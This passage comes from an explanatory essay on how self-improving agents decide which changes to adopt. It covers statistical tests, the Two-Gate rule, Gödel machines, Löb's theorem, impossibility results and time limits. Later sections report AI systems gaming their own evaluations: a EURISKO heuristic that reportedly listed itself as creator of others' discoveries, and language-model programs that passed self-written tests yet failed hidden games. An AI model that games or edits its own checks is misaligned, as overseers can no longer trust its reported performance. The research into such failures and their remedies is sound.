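If a change has to pass only once, repeating the test lets in more bad changes, as with the dropped rules that got a second trial. Requiring a majority of passes lets in fewer. In another of Lu's examples, a bad change passes a noisy check 25% of the time but passes at least two of three independent checks 16% of the time.

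### Using the same test cases again

These calculations assume that every proposal is tested on new deliveries. At the rates above, the first 100 proposals would use about 6.2 million. Testing them all on the same stored deliveries would require fewer, but it would break the guarantee, because the results of earlier tests influence the next proposal.

In an extreme example from Lu, an evaluator secretly picks one of 100 tasks, and the agent has 100 candidates, each of which can do only one of the tasks. The first candidate has a 1% chance of passing. After 90 failures, the agent has ruled out 90 tasks, so the next candidate has a 10% chance, and if the first 99 all fail, the last is certain to pass. The agent never saw the hidden task, but it learned from every rejection. If the evaluator had picked a new task at random each time, every candidate's chance would have stayed at 1%.

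An agent can also overfit to a large test set without trying to. Suppose the courier wants to predict which parcels will be late, and has 1,000 stored parcels, half of which were late. It tries 101 rules that guess at random from the digits of the parcel number, reverses every rule that scores below 50%, then lets all 101 vote. The vote will be right about 60% of the time on the stored parcels, but only 50% of the time on new ones. Splitting a 1% error budget equally over the 102 tests would set the passing score at about 57%, so the useless vote would still pass.

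The most direct fix is to use new cases for each proposal. Another is to limit what the agent learns from the old ones. If it learns only whether each proposal was accepted or rejected, and knows nothing else about the test cases, 100 tests can lead it to at most 2¹⁰⁰ different proposals. An error budget can cover all of them in advance. With a two-point threshold and a 1% error budget, one set of about 369,600 cases is enough to test all 100 proposals.

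In 2015, Cynthia Dwork and colleagues showed that adding a little random noise to the reported scores makes it safe to use the same data to answer many more questions, because the noise hides the details of individual cases. A related method, the reusable holdout, reports the score from the training data unless the score from the test data is clearly different. With either method, an agent can still learn something new from the test cases only a limited number of times.

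### Changes that enlarge what the agent can represent

The agent can also reuse a test set if it decides beforehand on the whole family of rules it might ever adopt. That is harder for an agent that can give itself new kinds of rule. Lu distinguishes gaining new kinds of rule from merely searching better, using small programs that combine eight yes-or-no inputs through seven gates. Each gate is an AND, an OR or an exclusive OR. All the gates start as AND, and a repair program changes them until the result matches a target.

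The repair program can produce 3⁴ = 81 different functions if it may change only the four gates nearest the inputs, and 3⁷ = 2,187 if it may change all seven. Lu compared trying the candidates in order with skipping any that earlier counterexamples had ruled out. With all seven gates open to change, skipping reduced the average number of calls to the checker from 1,094 to about 10. Both methods solved the same 2,187 targets, most of which no search method could have reached with only four gates open. A higher score within a limited number of attempts could therefore come from a more efficient search or from letting the program change more gates.

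In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang and colleagues explain why an agent that keeps enlarging the set of rules it can choose from may lose the ability to learn from its data. In their example, the agent classifies points x between −1 and 1 by whether a polynomial is positive or negative at x. The courier could use such a rule to predict late parcels, with x as the time of day. A polynomial of degree 1 can switch once, from "on time" to "late". One of degree 2 can switch twice, so it can predict that parcels will be late during the rush hour and on time before and after it. The agent gains new rules when it raises the degree, but not when it only changes how it searches for the coefficients.

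Suppose the agent raises the degree of its polynomial whenever that improves its score on past deliveries. With 200 deliveries at different times of day, a polynomial of degree 199 can fit every delay exactly, even if the delays were random. Each increase looked like an improvement, but the perfect score is no evidence that the rule will predict the next delivery.

The VC dimension measures the richness of a family of rules. It is the size of the largest set of points that the family's rules can label in every possible way. For polynomials of degree at most d, it is d + 1. Wang and colleagues take the union of all the families that the agent could adopt through its way of modifying itself. They prove that a PAC guarantee covering every distribution of data exists if and only if this union has a finite VC dimension.

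The VC dimension of the reachable rules is the largest number of points they can label in every possible way. If it is finite, then with enough data the measured error of every reachable rule, including the one the agent ends up with, will probably be close to its true error. If it is infinite, then for any number of examples m, there is a world in which the agent's error stays high. To construct one, take 2m points that the reachable rules can label in every possible way, make them equally likely, and label each one by a coin toss. Some reachable rule labels them all correctly, but the agent has seen at most m of them and can only guess the labels of the others, so its expected error is at least 25%.

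Limiting each family separately isn't enough. An agent that considers only one rule at a time always has a family with a VC dimension of zero, but if it can move from there to any other rule, the union of these families is still unlimited.

The theorem concerns the worst case, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that large neural networks often do far better than such bounds suggest. Learning theory also has a weaker guarantee, in which the number of examples needed may depend on which rule is best. This guarantee holds for polynomials of unlimited degree if the learner penalises high degrees enough. So an agent without a fixed limit may still learn well, but it can't calculate in advance how much data it will need.

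### The Two-Gate rule

Wang and colleagues propose an acceptance rule with two parts. Before looking at the test data, the agent fixes a family G with a VC dimension of at most K, which has to include the rules it starts with. It accepts a change only if

- the measured error on the test data falls by at least 2ε + τ, and
- every rule in the new family belongs to G.

Here τ is the improvement the agent insists on, and ε is an allowance for chance, large enough that, with high probability, no rule in G has a measured error more than ε away from its true error. The proof takes one line:

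true error of new rule ≤ measured error of new rule + ε ≤ measured error of old rule − ε − τ ≤ true error of old rule − τ.

Because ε covers all of G at once, the agent can test any number of proposals on the same data without raising the probability of a mistake. Each accepted change lowers the true error by at least τ, which limits how many changes the agent can accept. If the agent starts with an error of 30%, the best rule in G has an error of 10%, and τ is one percentage point, it can accept at most 20 changes.

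This is probable improvement. If the agent also picks the rule with the fewest training errors from each family it adopts, it gets near-best performance, but only relative to the best rule in the last family it adopted. An agent that stops at straight lines may perform much worse than the best polynomial in G.

The allowance ε is proportional to √((K + ln(1/δ)) / n), where n is the number of test cases. For polynomials of degree 10, K is 11. If the constant in front of the square root were 1, the agent would need about 156,000 cases to bring 2ε to two points with δ = 1%. The same cases would serve for every proposal, unlike the 71,600 trials for the hundredth proposal in the earlier calculation. With 200 cases, 2ε would be about 56 points, so the agent would rarely accept a proposal.

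For a program that rewrites its own code, the second condition is harder to check. Nobody has a simple formula for how much a new tool or a longer memory adds to the range of things the program can do, and two additions that are harmless separately may add a lot in combination. Wang and colleagues leave this as an open problem. The guarantee also fails if the agent adjusts K, ε or τ after seeing the test data, or if it can rewrite the acceptance rule. Wang and colleagues suggest making the rule unchangeable, enforcing it from outside, or requiring every change to the rule to preserve the limit on G, but they don't claim to have solved the problem of how to check the checker itself.

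### When adopting a change alters the world

All these methods also assume that the tasks stay the same after the agent adopts the change. Suppose the courier program finds a quiet side street, and replaying last month's harbour deliveries through it shows a gain of five points. When all 40 of the firm's vans take the street, they block it. The program measured the stored traffic correctly, but that traffic didn't include the firm's own vans on the side street.

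Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *When Better Gets Worse*, use the term improvement fidelity for how well gains in a test correspond to gains after adoption. Let M[π] be the world as it responds to an agent that acts by policy π. If the agent replaces π by π′, the gain that matters is

J(π′ in M[π′]) − J(π in M[π]),

where J is average performance. The replay instead measured both policies in last month's traffic.

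A test can be accurate on average and still fail on the changes an agent actually proposes. For example, take 100 policies with true values spaced evenly from 0 to 1, and a test that gets every value right except for two neighbours, whose values it swaps. Its average error is only 0.0002. But if the agent always proposes to replace the better neighbour with the worse one, the test will be wrong about every proposal. Each mistake lowers the true value by only about 0.01, but a response from the rest of the world can make such errors much larger.

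Wang and colleagues measured how often this happens in three simulated games, which were Leduc and Kuhn, two simplified forms of poker, and a group game from the Melting Pot suite. They used 30 starting situations in each game, with a fixed set of possible updates and the option of changing nothing. In 51 of the 90 situations, none of the options that scored best in a quick test was among the best once the other players had responded. In a separate experiment with Leduc poker, 2.5% of the updates that scored as improvements in the quick test made the agent worse when opponents had one step to adapt, and 51.7% did when opponents had eight.

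The obvious remedy is to let the other players adapt during the test, but that takes a lot of computation. Wang and colleagues therefore designed PIVOT-KG, a method for choosing which updates to test this way. It first learns from separate examples how far off the simpler test, without adaptation, tends to be. It then repeatedly picks the update whose full test should most improve the final choice for the computation required. An update that is almost certainly bad isn't worth testing fully, and neither is one that would be chosen whatever the result.

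One experiment with this approach used a driving simulation where other cars react to the agent. The agent had eight possible updates and could test only four. Across 120 situations, the average regret, or shortfall against the best available option, was 0.0435 when the agent chose the four at random and 0.0055 when it used PIVOT-KG. In Leduc poker, with two resource-intensive tests, regret fell from 0.046 to 0.009.

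Other results were less encouraging. In Kuhn poker, regret fell only from 0.058 to 0.056. The main Melting Pot comparison was too noisy to be conclusive, and in another, PIVOT-KG did worse than random choice. Two earlier versions of the driving experiment showed no clear difference at the planned number of tests. The method seems to help when the test that uses fewer resources ranks the wrong option first and the test that uses more is precise enough to correct it. It makes better use of a few tests, but it doesn't put a limit on the probability of adopting a harmful change.

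Lu's acceptance rule can provide such a limit if the agent knows b, the largest amount by which the gain in the test may exceed the gain after adoption. The rule adds b to the threshold. The agent can't learn b by running more trials of the same kind. If every trial shows a gain of 1 but adopting the change causes a loss of 1, extra trials only make the agent more confident that the change helps. Setting b to 2 would prevent the agent from adopting that change, but it would also block every other change, since no measured gain can exceed 1.

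The courier could look for a smaller value of b by sending two vans down the side street, but two vans won't cause the jam that 40 would. It could simulate all 40 instead, but the guarantee would then depend on how well the simulator predicts traffic that nobody has seen yet.

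## Adopting only changes that are proved to help

A harmful change may look good in every case that a simulation covers, but a proof can cover all possible cases. Suppose the courier program checks twice per plan whether the ring road is closed, and the answer cannot change between the checks. Deleting the second check leaves every route the same and saves a little time on each plan. The program can prove this from its own code without making any deliveries, whereas a statistical test might need thousands of deliveries to detect such a small saving. The strictest acceptance rule requires a proof like this for every change. Any change adopted under that rule is certain to be an improvement, provided that the assumptions behind the proof are true.

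### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help. It starts with one part that deals with the outside world by any ordinary method, good or bad, and another that searches for proofs. The machine may rewrite both, so it can also change how it searches for proofs.

The proofs start from six kinds of axiom:

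- Hardware axioms describe how each step of computation changes the machine's memory.
- Reward axioms give the value of events, such as a punctual delivery, and the cost of each computation and action.
- Environment axioms limit how the world may respond. They might list several possible patterns of traffic without specifying which is the real one.
- Uncertainty axioms contain the usual rules of arithmetic, probability and the handling of symbols.
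- Initial-state axioms describe what was in memory at the start, including the machine's own code. There is nothing paradoxical about this, since a program can contain instructions for printing its own text.
- Utility axioms define the overall goal, such as the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's life.

The proof searcher can add an axiom to a proof, apply a rule of inference, or delete a line to free memory. It can also copy the current contents of part of memory into the proof as an observed fact. There is no other way to add a line, so a proof can't contain an invalid step. But an observed fact concerns only the memory. If a faulty scanner reports that a parcel has arrived, the machine can prove that it received this report, but it needs another axiom to conclude anything about the parcel.

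To find proofs, the machine tries small programs that write them. It assigns each program a probability in advance and divides its time accordingly. In phase i, a program with probability P may run for 2ⁱ × P steps, so one with a probability of 1/8 gets one step in phase 3 and 128 steps in phase 10. If some program can write the required proof, the machine will eventually give it enough time, but this may take very long. If a program needs 1,000 steps and has a probability of one in a million, the search may take about four billion steps to finish running it.

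The machine rewrites itself when it proves what Schmidhuber calls a target theorem:

u(switch to the new code at time t₁) > u(keep the old code at time t₁).

Here u is the expected utility from time t₁ onwards, and t₁ is slightly in the future because checking the proof and making the switch take time. The machine only has to prove which side is larger, which is sometimes easy and doesn't require calculating either side. If a rewrite takes a second and makes part of the proof searcher twice as fast for years, the machine may be able to prove that the rewrite is worth that second without calculating how much utility it will gain in those years.

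### What "globally optimal" means

Schmidhuber proves that every rewrite the machine carries out is "globally optimal", by which he means that making it now has higher utility than waiting for the proof searcher to find an alternative. The resulting program is not necessarily the best possible one.

Suppose the courier program is expected to deliver 8,000 more parcels on time over its remaining life if it never changes. It finds a rewrite that would raise the total to 8,300 but prevent any further changes. If it kept its current code for another day, its searcher would find a rewrite that raises the total to 8,900. A program that accepted every improvement it found would adopt the first rewrite and stay at 8,300. The Gödel machine compares 8,300 with the value of keeping the old code, which is 8,900 because the old code would go on searching. The target theorem is therefore false for the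 first rewrite, so a machine whose axioms are true can't prove it.

The value of switching also includes the effects of every later change the new code would make, so one proof covers a rewrite's effects on all later rewrites. The machine may even delete its proof searcher if it proves that this would help, as it might in a world where the best it can do is press one lever as fast as possible. It may also change its utility function, but only if the new function is better by the standard of the old one.

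Schmidhuber assumes that the axioms are consistent, meaning that they don't lead to a contradiction. Improvement is certain only if they are also true, and an axiom such as the courier's, that the ring road never floods, can be false without contradicting the others. The utility function also has to agree with true performance. The machine can't escape these assumptions by searching for more proofs, because every proof starts from them. Schmidhuber accepts that real hardware makes errors and suggests that a realistic version would prove only that statements hold with some probability, which would make improvement probable at best.

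No one has built a complete Gödel machine, partly because the target theorem is hard to prove. To compare switching with not switching, the machine often has to determine how good its future decisions will be, and those decisions will depend on proofs it hasn't found yet.

### Löb's theorem

It would help if the machine could prove that whatever it proves is true. Let T be a consistent theory, that is, a set of axioms and rules of inference, which contains basic arithmetic and whose axioms a computer can list. Write □φ for the statement "T proves φ". One would expect □φ → φ ("if T proves φ, then φ is true") to be a harmless thing for T to prove. But Martin Löb showed in 1955 that

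if T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

So T can prove that a statement is true if T proves it only when T can already prove the statement. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) describes this limit as a proof system's inability to trust itself.

The theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which no consistent theory of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose T proves □φ → φ. Add "φ is false" to T as a new axiom to get a larger theory, T*. T* proves that φ is false, and also that φ would be true if T proved it. T* therefore proves that T doesn't prove φ. But if T doesn't prove φ, then adding "φ is false" to T can't cause a contradiction. So T* proves its own consistency, and by Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent. The new axiom must therefore contradict T, which means that T proves φ.

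Roxanne concluded too easily that her fuel gauge was always right. A consistent theory has the opposite problem, since it can't prove that all its theorems are true, even if they are.

### Approving a successor

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) studied agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. They found that Löb's theorem makes this approval difficult, a problem that became known as the Löbian obstacle.

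Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, study this approach in a simple model. An agent has a fallback action, such as keeping its present route. Another part of the agent, which it doesn't fully trust, suggests alternatives. The agent takes a suggested action only if the suggestion comes with a valid proof in the theory T that the action has at least as much expected utility as the fallback. As long as T's theorems are true, the agent never takes an action with lower expected utility than its fallback.

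Now suppose the suggestion is to build a successor that works in the same way and uses the same theory. To approve it, the agent has to prove three things:

1. The value of building the successor is the value of what the successor will go on to do.
2. The successor's fallback is at least as good as the agent's own.
3. Whatever the successor chooses will be at least as good as the successor's fallback.

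The agent may be able to prove statements 1 and 2 from what it knows about the world. For statement 3 it reads the successor's code. It can see that the successor will either take its fallback f, or take some action b for which it has a proof in T that

U(b) ≥ U(f),

where U is expected utility. The agent then has to get from "T proves U(b) ≥ U(f)" to "U(b) ≥ U(f)", and it has to do so for every action that the successor might choose. By Löb's theorem, T can supply this step for an action only if T already proves that the action is at least as good as the fallback. That would have to hold for all available actions, including driving the van into the harbour. The fallback would then be the worst thing the successor could do. If the fallback is any good, a theory with only true theorems proves nothing of the sort, so the agent can't approve the successor by this argument, even if the successor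 is an exact copy of itself.

The agent could instead work out each of the successor's decisions and check them one at a time. But much of the point of a better successor is that it will find proofs the present agent can't. Fallenstein and Soares returned to such successors in a paper announced in MIRI's *New report* (2015), where they call the problem of reasoning about them Vingean reflection. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley.)

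Giving the agent an axiom that its own proofs are true makes things worse, because the theory becomes inconsistent. Fallenstein and Soares show with an informal example how an agent could misuse such trust. In a courier's version, a program has to deliver a parcel but has no deadline. It considers waiting until tomorrow, when it will either deliver the parcel or have a proof that the parcel will still arrive eventually. Because it trusts its proofs, it concludes that the parcel will arrive either way and that waiting does no harm. The program reasons like this every day and never delivers the parcel. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox. The Löbian obstacle, which blocks many good rewrites, also prevents an agent that uses the ordinary axioms of mathematics, known as ZFC, from completing this argument for waiting. Such an agent delivers the parcel today if that is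 its fallback.

### Ways round the obstacle

An agent can safely trust a theory weaker than its own. Let T₀ be ZFC, let T₁ be ZFC plus the axiom that whatever ZFC proves is true, and build T₂ and later theories in the same way, each from the one before. An agent that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, which can approve one that uses T₅. After seven rewrites the agent is left with T₀ and can't justify another rewrite by this argument. Starting with T₁₀₀₀ would allow a thousand rewrites, but each successor would still have to reason with a weaker theory than its predecessor. To show that all these theories are consistent, one also has to assume that there is a kind of infinite set so large that ZFC can't prove it exists.

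Fallenstein and Soares find another approach more promising. It uses an endless sequence of theories, all with only true theorems, in which each theory proves that the next one's proofs can be trusted. The agent can therefore keep rewriting itself indefinitely, but it can trust its successor only about statements that some condition holds at every time, where a computer can check the condition for any given time. "The van never carries more than a tonne" has this form, but "The parcel will arrive some day" doesn't, because no amount of waiting would refute it. The argument for leaving the parcel until tomorrow therefore fails. Statements about total reward can also have the right form if later rewards count for less and less, since the agent can then put a limit on how much the rewards after a given date add to the total.

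Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) built a form of this self-trust into HOL, a system of logic for checking proofs by computer. Using an assumption about very large infinite sets, they justified the reasoning of an inner copy of the logic from within an outer copy, but the assumption can't be used again in the inner copy to justify a third. They extended the method to let someone verifying a self-replacing program use this reasoning several times.

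The agent can also keep the decisions for itself. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* proposes a restriction under which the second agent may think but not act (*Paradoxes of rational agency*, 2013). For a self-modifying program, this could mean limiting which parts of its code it may rewrite. The courier program might be allowed to replace the part that looks for proofs, but not the part that checks them and chooses the route. It could then get better at finding proofs but could never improve the way it checks them.

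Löb's theorem applies to proofs, and an agent that assigns probabilities to statements may not be subject to it. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* suggests that a method of estimating quantities from incomplete arguments could plausibly trust itself, because it can withdraw an estimate when given a better argument. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches conditions under which expected-utility maximisers would keep their properties from one version to the next. But Fallenstein and Soares point out that an earlier probabilistic system, designed to avoid the Löbian obstacle, was subject to the procrastination paradox in almost the same form.

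### A program that does well only if the rule rejects it

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no automatic acceptance rule can accept every improvement and nothing else for all programs. The proof assumes only that the rule is itself a program and always finishes with a yes or a no. Most acceptance rules don't involve proofs, but the result also covers tests and reviewing programs that meet these conditions.

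Their Theorem 1 uses a very simple kind of true performance. Let J(p) be 1 if program p, given the input 0, stops and outputs 1, and let J(p) be 0 otherwise. Write V(p, q) = 1 if the rule accepts the replacement of p by q, and V(p, q) = 0 if it rejects it. Take a program p that outputs 0, so that J(p) = 0. Then write a program q that does the following:

1. Compute V(p, q).
2. If the result is 1, output 0.
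3. If the result is 0, output 1.

The instructions for q mention q itself. Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that such a program exists, since a program can always obtain a copy of its own text. The program q always stops because V always stops.

If the rule accepts q, then q outputs 0 and is no better than p, so the rule isn't sound. If the rule rejects q, then q outputs 1 and is better than p, so the rule isn't complete. The rule can't avoid this error by running q first, because q would run the rule, which would run q, and so on. To be sure of finishing, the rule has to stop this at some point and accept or reject q before q produces an output.

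Moser and colleagues show that the argument works for any measure of performance that depends only on what a program does and ranks at least one possible behaviour above another. For the courier, q could deliver every parcel a day late if the rule accepts it and every parcel on time if the rule rejects it. The argument also covers a group of programs in which one proposes changes and another reviews them, because a single program could do the whole group's work.

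### Rice's theorem

Computer scientists will find the result familiar. In 1953, Henry Rice proved that if a property depends only on what a program computes, and some programs have it while others don't, then no program can decide for every program whether it has that property. The theorem applies to "outputs 1 when given 0" but not to "contains fewer than 100 lines", which is a property of the program's text. The proof for the first example starts with any program r and builds a new program that runs r and then outputs 1. The new program outputs 1 exactly when r stops, so a program that could always decide whether a program outputs 1 could also decide whether r ever stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that for every r.

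Once the old program p is fixed, Rice's theorem covers the property "is better than p". Moser and colleagues acknowledge that Theorem 1 is therefore close to a restatement of Rice's theorem, and that their proof methods are standard. Their construction adds an explicit example of a program that the rule gets wrong, and they use the same construction for a task that Rice's theorem doesn't address.

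That task is to find one improvement without judging every candidate. Suppose a search program can read the code that generates the proposals. It must return one of them whenever at least one is an improvement, and must never return one that isn't. Moser and colleagues construct a list of proposals in which the first is a program q and the rest are copies of the old program p. The program q runs the search program on this list, then outputs 0 if the search picks q and 1 if it doesn't. The search fails in both cases. If it picks q, then q is no better than p. If it doesn't, then q is an improvement, and the search has returned either nothing or a copy of p.

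### Rules that toss coins or hide their workings

A rule that tosses coins cannot be right with a probability of at least two thirds about every candidate if it always finishes, whatever the coins show. Suppose such a rule existed. Because it always finishes, there is a limit to how many tosses it makes on a given candidate, so a program that tosses no coins can go through every possible sequence of tosses and add up the probability that the rule accepts. The program accepts if this probability is above one half and rejects if it is below. With three tosses, for example, there are eight sequences, and if the rule accepts in six of them, the probability is 75% and the program accepts. The program would then be right about every candidate, which contradicts Theorem 1.

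Probable improvement is still possible, because it only limits how often the agent wrongly accepts a change. The result shows that no rule can make both wrongly accepting a change and missing a real improvement unlikely for every candidate. A rule can accept useless changes only 1% of the time, but it will then fail to accept some real improvements more than a third of the time.

Keeping the rule secret makes it harder to write the program that defeats it, but that program still exists. A rule that changes after each decision will also be wrong about some candidate at every stage. The theorems cover only programs that always finish, so they don't apply to rules that consult a person. Moser and colleagues take this as a reason to base some decisions on something outside the loop, though it doesn't guarantee that the person will judge correctly.

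### Why proofs miss infinitely many improvements

A Gödel machine with true axioms is sound, so it must be incomplete. Moser and colleagues show that any rule of this kind misses infinitely many real improvements. The argument again uses the simple measure J, which gives a program a score of 1 if it outputs 1 when given 0.

A rule that accepts a change only when someone supplies a valid proof that it helps must miss infinitely many real improvements. Suppose it missed only 12. A computer could then list every real improvement by generating every possible proof in turn, writing down each pair (p, q) for which it finds a proof that q is better than p, and adding the 12 missing pairs. Now take any program p, and let q be a program that outputs 1 immediately. If p never outputs 1, then q is better than p, so the pair will eventually appear on the list. If p does output 1, running it will show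 this. By running p and extending the list at the same time, the computer could always determine whether p outputs 1, which Rice's theorem rules out. The same contradiction arises for any finite number of missed improvements.

With this measure, a new program's success is easy to prove, because the record of a successful run is a proof. But some old programs run forever and this can't be proved from the axioms, so the rule rejects improvements on them. Adding axioms would let the rule accept some of these improvements, but it would still reject infinitely many, at least as long as a computer can list the axioms.

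It is less clear how much this matters in practice. Schmidhuber had already noted that Rice's theorem might leave a Gödel machine with only trivial improvements to prove. He replied that the theorem concerns functions with infinitely many possible inputs, whereas a real machine will encounter a limited number of events in its lifetime. Moser and colleagues do not claim that self-improvement is impossible, or that no useful rule exists for a restricted set of changes. Their theorems show that each rule is wrong about some candidate, but not that anyone would ever propose that candidate. The courier program's rule might be wrong about a program designed to defeat it, yet right about every change of route that the courier program considers in ten years.

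One can also ask for proofs of something easier than improvement. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin suggests that each change a program makes to itself should carry a proof, so that others can verify chosen properties of the whole program. The courier program might have to prove that no rewrite will ever load a van beyond its limit, but a rewrite could still make its deliveries slower.

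### What a time limit restores

Real tests have a time limit. Moser and colleagues define a limited score, J_T(p), which is 1 if p outputs 1 within T steps and 0 otherwise. Suppose a generator has a limited time to produce each of B candidates. A search program can run the old version and all B candidates for T steps each, then return the first candidate that scores higher than the old version. This search always finishes, returns only candidates that improve J_T, and finds one if the generator produced one in time.

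The program that defeated the unlimited rule fails here because it runs out of time. It has to run the whole search before it can choose its output. But the search may run that program for T steps, in addition to running the others, so the program can't finish the search within T steps. It scores 0, and the search correctly ignores it. The limits can also grow with the size of the program, as long as the search can calculate them beforehand.

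The result extends to agents that interact with a world, but only under strong assumptions. There must be finitely many actions and observations, a fixed number of steps, a limit on the agent's computation at each step, and known probabilities and rewards that are exact fractions. The search can then add up the value of every possible history. A courier's route with 20 junctions and three possible traffic conditions at each would produce about 3.5 billion histories per candidate. If the probabilities were arbitrary real numbers, no program could always tell whether two scores were equal, so the rule would have to require a clear margin between them.

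### When the score rises and true performance falls

A rule that correctly judges the time-limited score can still let true performance decline round after round. Moser and colleagues prove this in Proposition 2 with a series of very simple programs. Suppose there are six tasks, and the right answer to each is 1. True performance is the number of tasks a program gets right, however long it takes, and the score is the number it gets right within the time limit.

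The original program, p₀, gets all six tasks right but waits until just after the time limit before it answers. Each new version answers one more task immediately and gives the wrong answer to one more:

| Program | Right in time | Right but late | Wrong | Score | True performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p₀ | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| p₁ | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| p₂ | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| p₃ | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

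The rule accepts all three changes, and each one does raise the score, but together they halve the agent's true performance. With 2k tasks, the same construction gives k rounds in which the score rises from 0 to k and true performance falls from 2k to k. None of these programs refers to the rule or contains code to deceive it. Each one replaces slow right answers, which the rule doesn't count, with a smaller number of fast right answers.

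This is a real loss only if late answers have some value. If the courier program has 30 seconds to plan a route before the van leaves, a perfect plan that arrives a minute late is useless. The definition of true performance should then include the time limit, and p₃ is the best of the four. If the program plans tomorrow's routes overnight and the 30-second limit is there only to shorten testing, p₀ is the best.

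Moser and colleagues recommend a short time limit for each round and an occasional test with a longer one. The agent also has to keep its old versions, because a longer test of p₃ alone would show three right answers, the same as before. The agent would discover what it had lost only by giving p₀ the same test and seeing it get all six right. Even then, a program could wait until just after the longer limit. It remains an open question how quickly performance could decline if the source of the proposals adapted to the schedule of longer tests.

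## When the agent can influence the test that judges it

The programs p₀ to p₃ got worse while their score went up, although none of them could change how the score worked. Many agents can change how they are scored. Suppose the courier program keeps a list of 100 test deliveries, 40 to the harbour, where half its parcels arrive on time, and 60 to nearby streets, where 90% do. It scores 74%. If it replaces 30 of the harbour tests with tests in nearby streets, it scores 86% without changing any of its routes. An agent can spoil its own test in this way without trying to cheat. The courier program might, for example, have replaced those harbour tests because the ferry timetable makes their results erratic.

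### EURISKO's worth numbers

Lenat's program EURISKO, which could edit and test its own heuristics, was exposed to this problem in the early 1980s. His paper *EURISKO* (1983) describes the program's knowledge as a network of units, one for each concept or heuristic, with named slots that the program could read and change. One slot held the unit's "worth", a number for how valuable it was. For example, the operation that joins two sets had a worth of 650.

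These numbers changed with experience. Lenat had EURISKO design fleets for a game of space battles, and after many simulated battles it found that ships could easily carry enough armour to resist energy guns. The Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko the Computer With a Mind of Its Own* reports that the worth of energy guns eventually dropped from 500 to 100, on a scale up to 1,000. The rules of the game decided which fleet won, and EURISKO only had to infer from the results how useful the guns were.

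A heuristic for finding new concepts is harder to evaluate, because its value depends on what it helps discover. According to a story that has circulated since the 1980s, one new heuristic's worth kept rising although it discovered nothing, because it looked for valuable concepts that other heuristics had found and listed itself as their creator.

Lenat's 1983 paper describes a design that would allow this. Units could have a slot naming their creator, and EURISKO could use these slots to look for patterns in everything a particular heuristic had produced. The evidence about a heuristic's success was therefore in slots that heuristics could edit. The story concerns a single heuristic, so it doesn't show how often this happened.

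The arrangement grew out of an earlier program, AM, which explored mathematics. Lenat and Brown explain in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* that some of AM's heuristics guided it to new concepts and others evaluated how useful and interesting those concepts were. When Lenat made heuristics a subject for discovery, the program could also revise the heuristics that did the evaluating.

EURISKO had firmer evidence about running times. Each heuristic had a quick test for whether it might apply and a slower test for whether it really did. EURISKO timed both tests and often found new heuristics whose "quick" test was the slower one. Lenat had also hoped the program would improve the code that controlled its main loop, but he reports that its attempts "always resulted in bugs", partly because it had too little knowledge of programming.

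### Tests that the agent writes itself

Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, measured how much an agent's results on its own tests can differ from its real performance. They asked a language model to write a program that plays an Atari game, along with tests for that program. The model could revise both over ten rounds. They then ran the final program in hidden games where the controls behaved differently, for example by sometimes repeating the previous move.

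Seven language models each wrote programs for five games. All 35 final programs scored at least 0.70 out of 1 on the tests of the model that wrote them, but 15 did worse than random play in the hidden games. Six of the seven Pong programs lost every point, including one by GPT-5.5 that had a perfect score on the model's tests.

Some programs never learned to play, and others got worse after they had learned. In one run of Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, the hidden score rose to 17.6, fell to 7.5, recovered to 18.1 and ended at 12.2. The program passed nearly all of its own tests throughout, so the test results gave the model no reason to return to an earlier, better version.

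Letting the model write the tests explains only part of this gap. The hidden games also had unfamiliar controls, so an honest outside tester who didn't know about them would have overestimated the programs too.

Guo and colleagues tried to improve the tests by adding rules. One rule allowed the model to make its tests stricter but never easier. Another required every new program to beat a trivial one. With either rule, four of the six models in this experiment had a lower hidden Breakout score than with no rule. A stricter test can still cover the wrong cases. For example, the courier could demand faster deliveries in nearby streets and never test the harbour.

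They also prove a limit on any acceptance rule that uses only evidence the agent can see. Let α be the probability that the rule rejects a change that does no harm, and β the probability that it accepts a harmful one. Then

α + β ≥ 1 − TV,

where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that any visible result has in the two cases. Suppose harmless changes pass the courier's own tests 98% of the time and harmful ones pass 95% of the time. If the program sees only whether a change passed, TV is 3%, so the two error probabilities add up to at least 97%. Accepting every change that passes gives errors of 2% and 95%, and no cleverer use of the same results can reduce the total. Roxanne's log was the extreme case, with a TV of zero. Where an agent's own tests do separate good changes from bad ones, TV is larger and the limit matters less.

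### A hidden check that answers only yes or no

Guo and colleagues' remedy leaves the agent its own tests but adds a check that it can't see or edit. The check plays the current program and the proposed one in a fixed set of hidden games, separate from those used for the final evaluation. If b is the current program's score and c is the new one's, it accepts the change when

c ≥ b − δ,

where δ is a small allowance. Otherwise it restores the previous program together with its tests. The agent learns only whether the check accepted the change.

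On Breakout, the average final score was higher with this check than without protection for all six models. With Gemini-3-Flash, it rose from 7.9 to 30.0. Each average comes from three runs, some of which differed widely. When Guo and colleagues let the agent see the check's scores, the average final score was lower for five models and the same for the sixth. The largest drop was from 35.1 to 12.7, which fits the earlier warning about reusing a test set.

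How much of the benefit came from hiding the check? In the main experiment the number of proposals could vary, so Guo and colleagues also compared the methods on four models with equal numbers of proposals:

| Acceptance rule | Average final score | Average loss from the best version |
|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 7.7 | 6.9 |
| Agent's own tests | 13.9 | 0.5 |
| Hidden check | 15.4 | 0.4 |

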